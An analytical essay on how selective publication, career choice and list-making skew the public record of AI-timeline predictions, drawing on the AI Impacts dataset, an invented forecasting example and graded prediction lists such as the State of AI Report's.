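The best test would compare the same people's public and private predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* makes a cruder comparison, between surveys and public statements by similar kinds of people. Each date is the first year in which AI is predicted to be more likely than not to exist.

| Survey | Participants | Median in public statements | Median in survey | Survey later by |
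|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| Klein | futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | within range |
| Bainbridge | others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

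AI Impacts infers that selective publication makes the median date predicted in public statements less than a decade too early. It reasons that surveys should suffer little from this bias, and their medians are rarely more than a decade later than those of comparable statements.

The evidence for this figure is thin. AI Impacts calls the comparison rough and did not try to control for most differences between the groups. The public statements since 2000 come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison. For the three surveys with mixed participants, the range from public statements is between 11 and 32 years wide, so a fairly large bias could go unnoticed.

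The four exact differences average about 10 years, but that average depends on the Bainbridge survey. AI Impacts compares the survey with a median of 2062 for "others", while another table on the same page gives the median for "others" since 2000 as 2101. If 2101 were used, the survey would be 16 years earlier than the public statements instead of 23 years later, and the four differences would average zero.

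Another flaw in the data could hide a real gap. Someone who thinks AI is likely by 2030 will say yes if an interviewer asks whether it is likely by 2060, and that answer will enter the data as a prediction for 2060. This makes public predictions look later than the beliefs behind them.

The contrast is sharper for the 1960s and 1970s. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, quotes two founders of the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. All six pre-1980 predictions in the AI Impacts dataset put AI less than 30 years away. But in a 1972 survey described in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, less than a third of participants expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median estimate was 50 years away.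 That median has also proved too early by most definitions, but the researchers surveyed were far less optimistic than their most quoted colleagues.

### A collection of 95 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the original version of the dataset behind these comparisons for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the dataset in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* to test whether experts predict differently from other people.

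Armstrong first reduced each statement to one date. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the named year if someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, and the median member's date for a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used it unadjusted. He read extracts to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could describe a range or an end date.

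These rules can assign different dates to people who mean the same thing. "In about 100 years" becomes 100 years, but "within about 100 years" may become 50. AI Impacts therefore recorded two dates, the latest at which a statement implied AI was still unlikely and the earliest at which it implied AI was likely. The median dates were 2033 and 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules. The choice of rules moves the median by up to seven years, about as much as the bias AI Impacts was trying to measure. Neither method recovers the percentile a speaker had in mind, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that this percentile can differ from person to person.

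Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions has a weakness, because only predictions of AI before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes long waits. They also tested and rejected the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

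The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. Exactly 62 predictions were marked in that column. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others had both marked and unmarked predictions, because they gave reasons for some and not for others. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

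AI Impacts also removed survey summaries, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. It sorted the people who made them into four groups by field, and Armstrong then calculated how far ahead each group's predicted dates were.

| Group | Median date (since 2000) | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
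|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but the numbers are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 58 predictions, only eight of them from "others", so the 13 percent would be a single person. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

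The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers could arise because optimists choose to work on AGI, or because AGI researchers know something their colleagues don't. AI Impacts accepts that it can't rule out the second explanation, and treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection. If most of the gap is bias, career choice distorts the record about twice as much as selective publication does, and surveying more researchers won't correct that distortion.

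### One hundred forecasters and 24 quotations

An invented example shows how much selection can skew the recorded forecasts even when the group is unbiased. Suppose 100 people forecast when the same technology will arrive, and it turns out to take 20 years. Each person's distribution is lognormal with σ = 1. Their medians also follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, centred on 20 years. Half the medians are therefore too early and half too late, and the 100 outcome percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for calibrated forecasters.

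Suppose journalists quote only people whose median is less than ten years away. The share of such people is Φ(ln(10/20)/1) = Φ(−0.69), or 24 percent.

| | All 100 | 24 quoted | 76 not quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 20 years | 6 years | 27 years |
| Forecasts that were too early | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| Average outcome percentile | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

A reader who checks the quotations will find that they were all too early. This can happen even if the journalists reported each forecast accurately and no forecaster exaggerated. Weaker selection has a smaller effect. If journalists also quoted a third of the people with later dates, the median quoted forecast would be about 10 years.

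The effect arises because the forecasters disagree about one event, so quoting the earliest dates means quoting the people whose errors are largest in the early direction. Quoting only the near dates would introduce no bias if they were forecasting 100 different events and half of the events with a stated median of six years arrived within six years. Predictions of AGI are much closer to the case of many forecasts of one event.

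### Lists of missed deadlines

Many of the best-known missed predictions came from company leaders. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, regards this as the old prediction with a new date. The milestones differ slightly, but Musk placed them similarly far ahead, at about 20 and 16 months. Marcus offered a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply.

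Other misses are harder to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) says this failed utterly, citing studies in which AI tools slowed programmers down. But those studies measured speed, while Amodei's prediction was about the share of code written by AI. In *2025 in ai predictions*, jessicata graded the prediction false, arguing that the number of lines is not the relevant measure. A commenter replied that Amodei probably did mean lines of code, though he too thought the prediction was probably wrong.

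Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions, including six of Musk's, made by 30 people since 1950. In 42 cases the person expected too much too soon. But the list leaves out successes, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. The 44 failures would be 73 percent of the total if these people made 60 predictions, but only 10 percent if they made 440. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has the same limitation because it includes categories for falsified and open predictions but none for correct ones.

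People who compile such lists can also misread percentiles. Shane Legg gave probabilities for different dates, and Keenable graded an early date that Legg had only called plausible. If Legg thought AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by that date, he expected the date to pass without it.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes as well as failures, and reports that one of five settled forecasts came true. This gives a success rate, but only for the "loudest" predictions, which selection affects most. Even if the five were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 72 percent.

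### A complete record

The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. By its 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the record is complete, readers can calculate a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

The authors grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* records a prediction that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score, 90.88 percent, with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted a hit for a model that scored 89.53 percent with about a fifth of the parameters. They also counted a hit for the prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart, partly because one reached number 27 in Germany. They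 counted a third after broadening "acquires" a chip company to "acquires or builds". Removing these three hits would lower the hit rate from 48 to 43 percent, so generous grading matters less here than leaving out a whole category would.

Of the 23 misses, 22 were events that had not happened by the deadline. This is weaker evidence of optimism about pace than it looks, because it follows largely from the wording. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only if the event doesn't happen in time. It can't miss by naming too late a date, because an event that happens in the first month counts as a hit. The same is true of nearly every entry on a list of missed deadlines. Five of the 69 predictions said that things would stay much as they were, for instance that no rival would dent Nvidia's market position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial hit.

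The forecasters say that many of their misses were timing errors. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, and by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They also argue that their hit rate should not be compared with a coin flip, because most of their predictions are about unusual events. A hit rate of 48 percent is impressive if only 10 percent of such events happen in a given year, but nobody has measured that share.

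Even this record can't show whether the authors were calibrated, because they gave no probabilities.

| Average probability the authors had in mind | Hits expected from 69 | The 33 actual hits would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | their probabilities were too low |
| 48% | 33 | their probabilities were right on average |
| 70% | 48 | their probabilities were too high |

If each prediction had included a probability, it would have been clear which row applies. Elicited forecasts, such as those from Metaculus, include probabilities, which gives them an advantage over even a complete list of published yes-or-no predictions.

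### Public predictions that proved too late

People have also underestimated AI, but these errors are less noticeable because no deadline is missed. In 2023 jessicata predicted that AI in 2025 would probably still fail at a task much like writing 20 words with a specified pattern of repetitions. She later graded this false because she had underestimated language models. Keenable's two exceptions are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was too pessimistic about computer chess in the 1960s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020. The State of AI Report's only underestimate was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off in 2025. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

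jessicata's collection still leans the other way. Of its 11 graded predictions about 2025, eight expected too much of AI, one too little, one was correct and one partly correct. One of the eight came with a probability of only 60 percent, so its failure says little about that forecaster. jessicata also warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

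Todd reaches a different result for the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, but their predictions were only slightly too early. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that company leaders are obviously selected for optimism and need to raise money, but also know the most about the next generation of systems. Their recent record doesn't show whether the bias or the knowledge matters more, because when progress is faster than most people expect, the most accurate forecasters will tend to be those who gave early dates, whatever their reasons. In the 1970s, the same kind of selection for optimism brought the least accurate forecasts to public attention.
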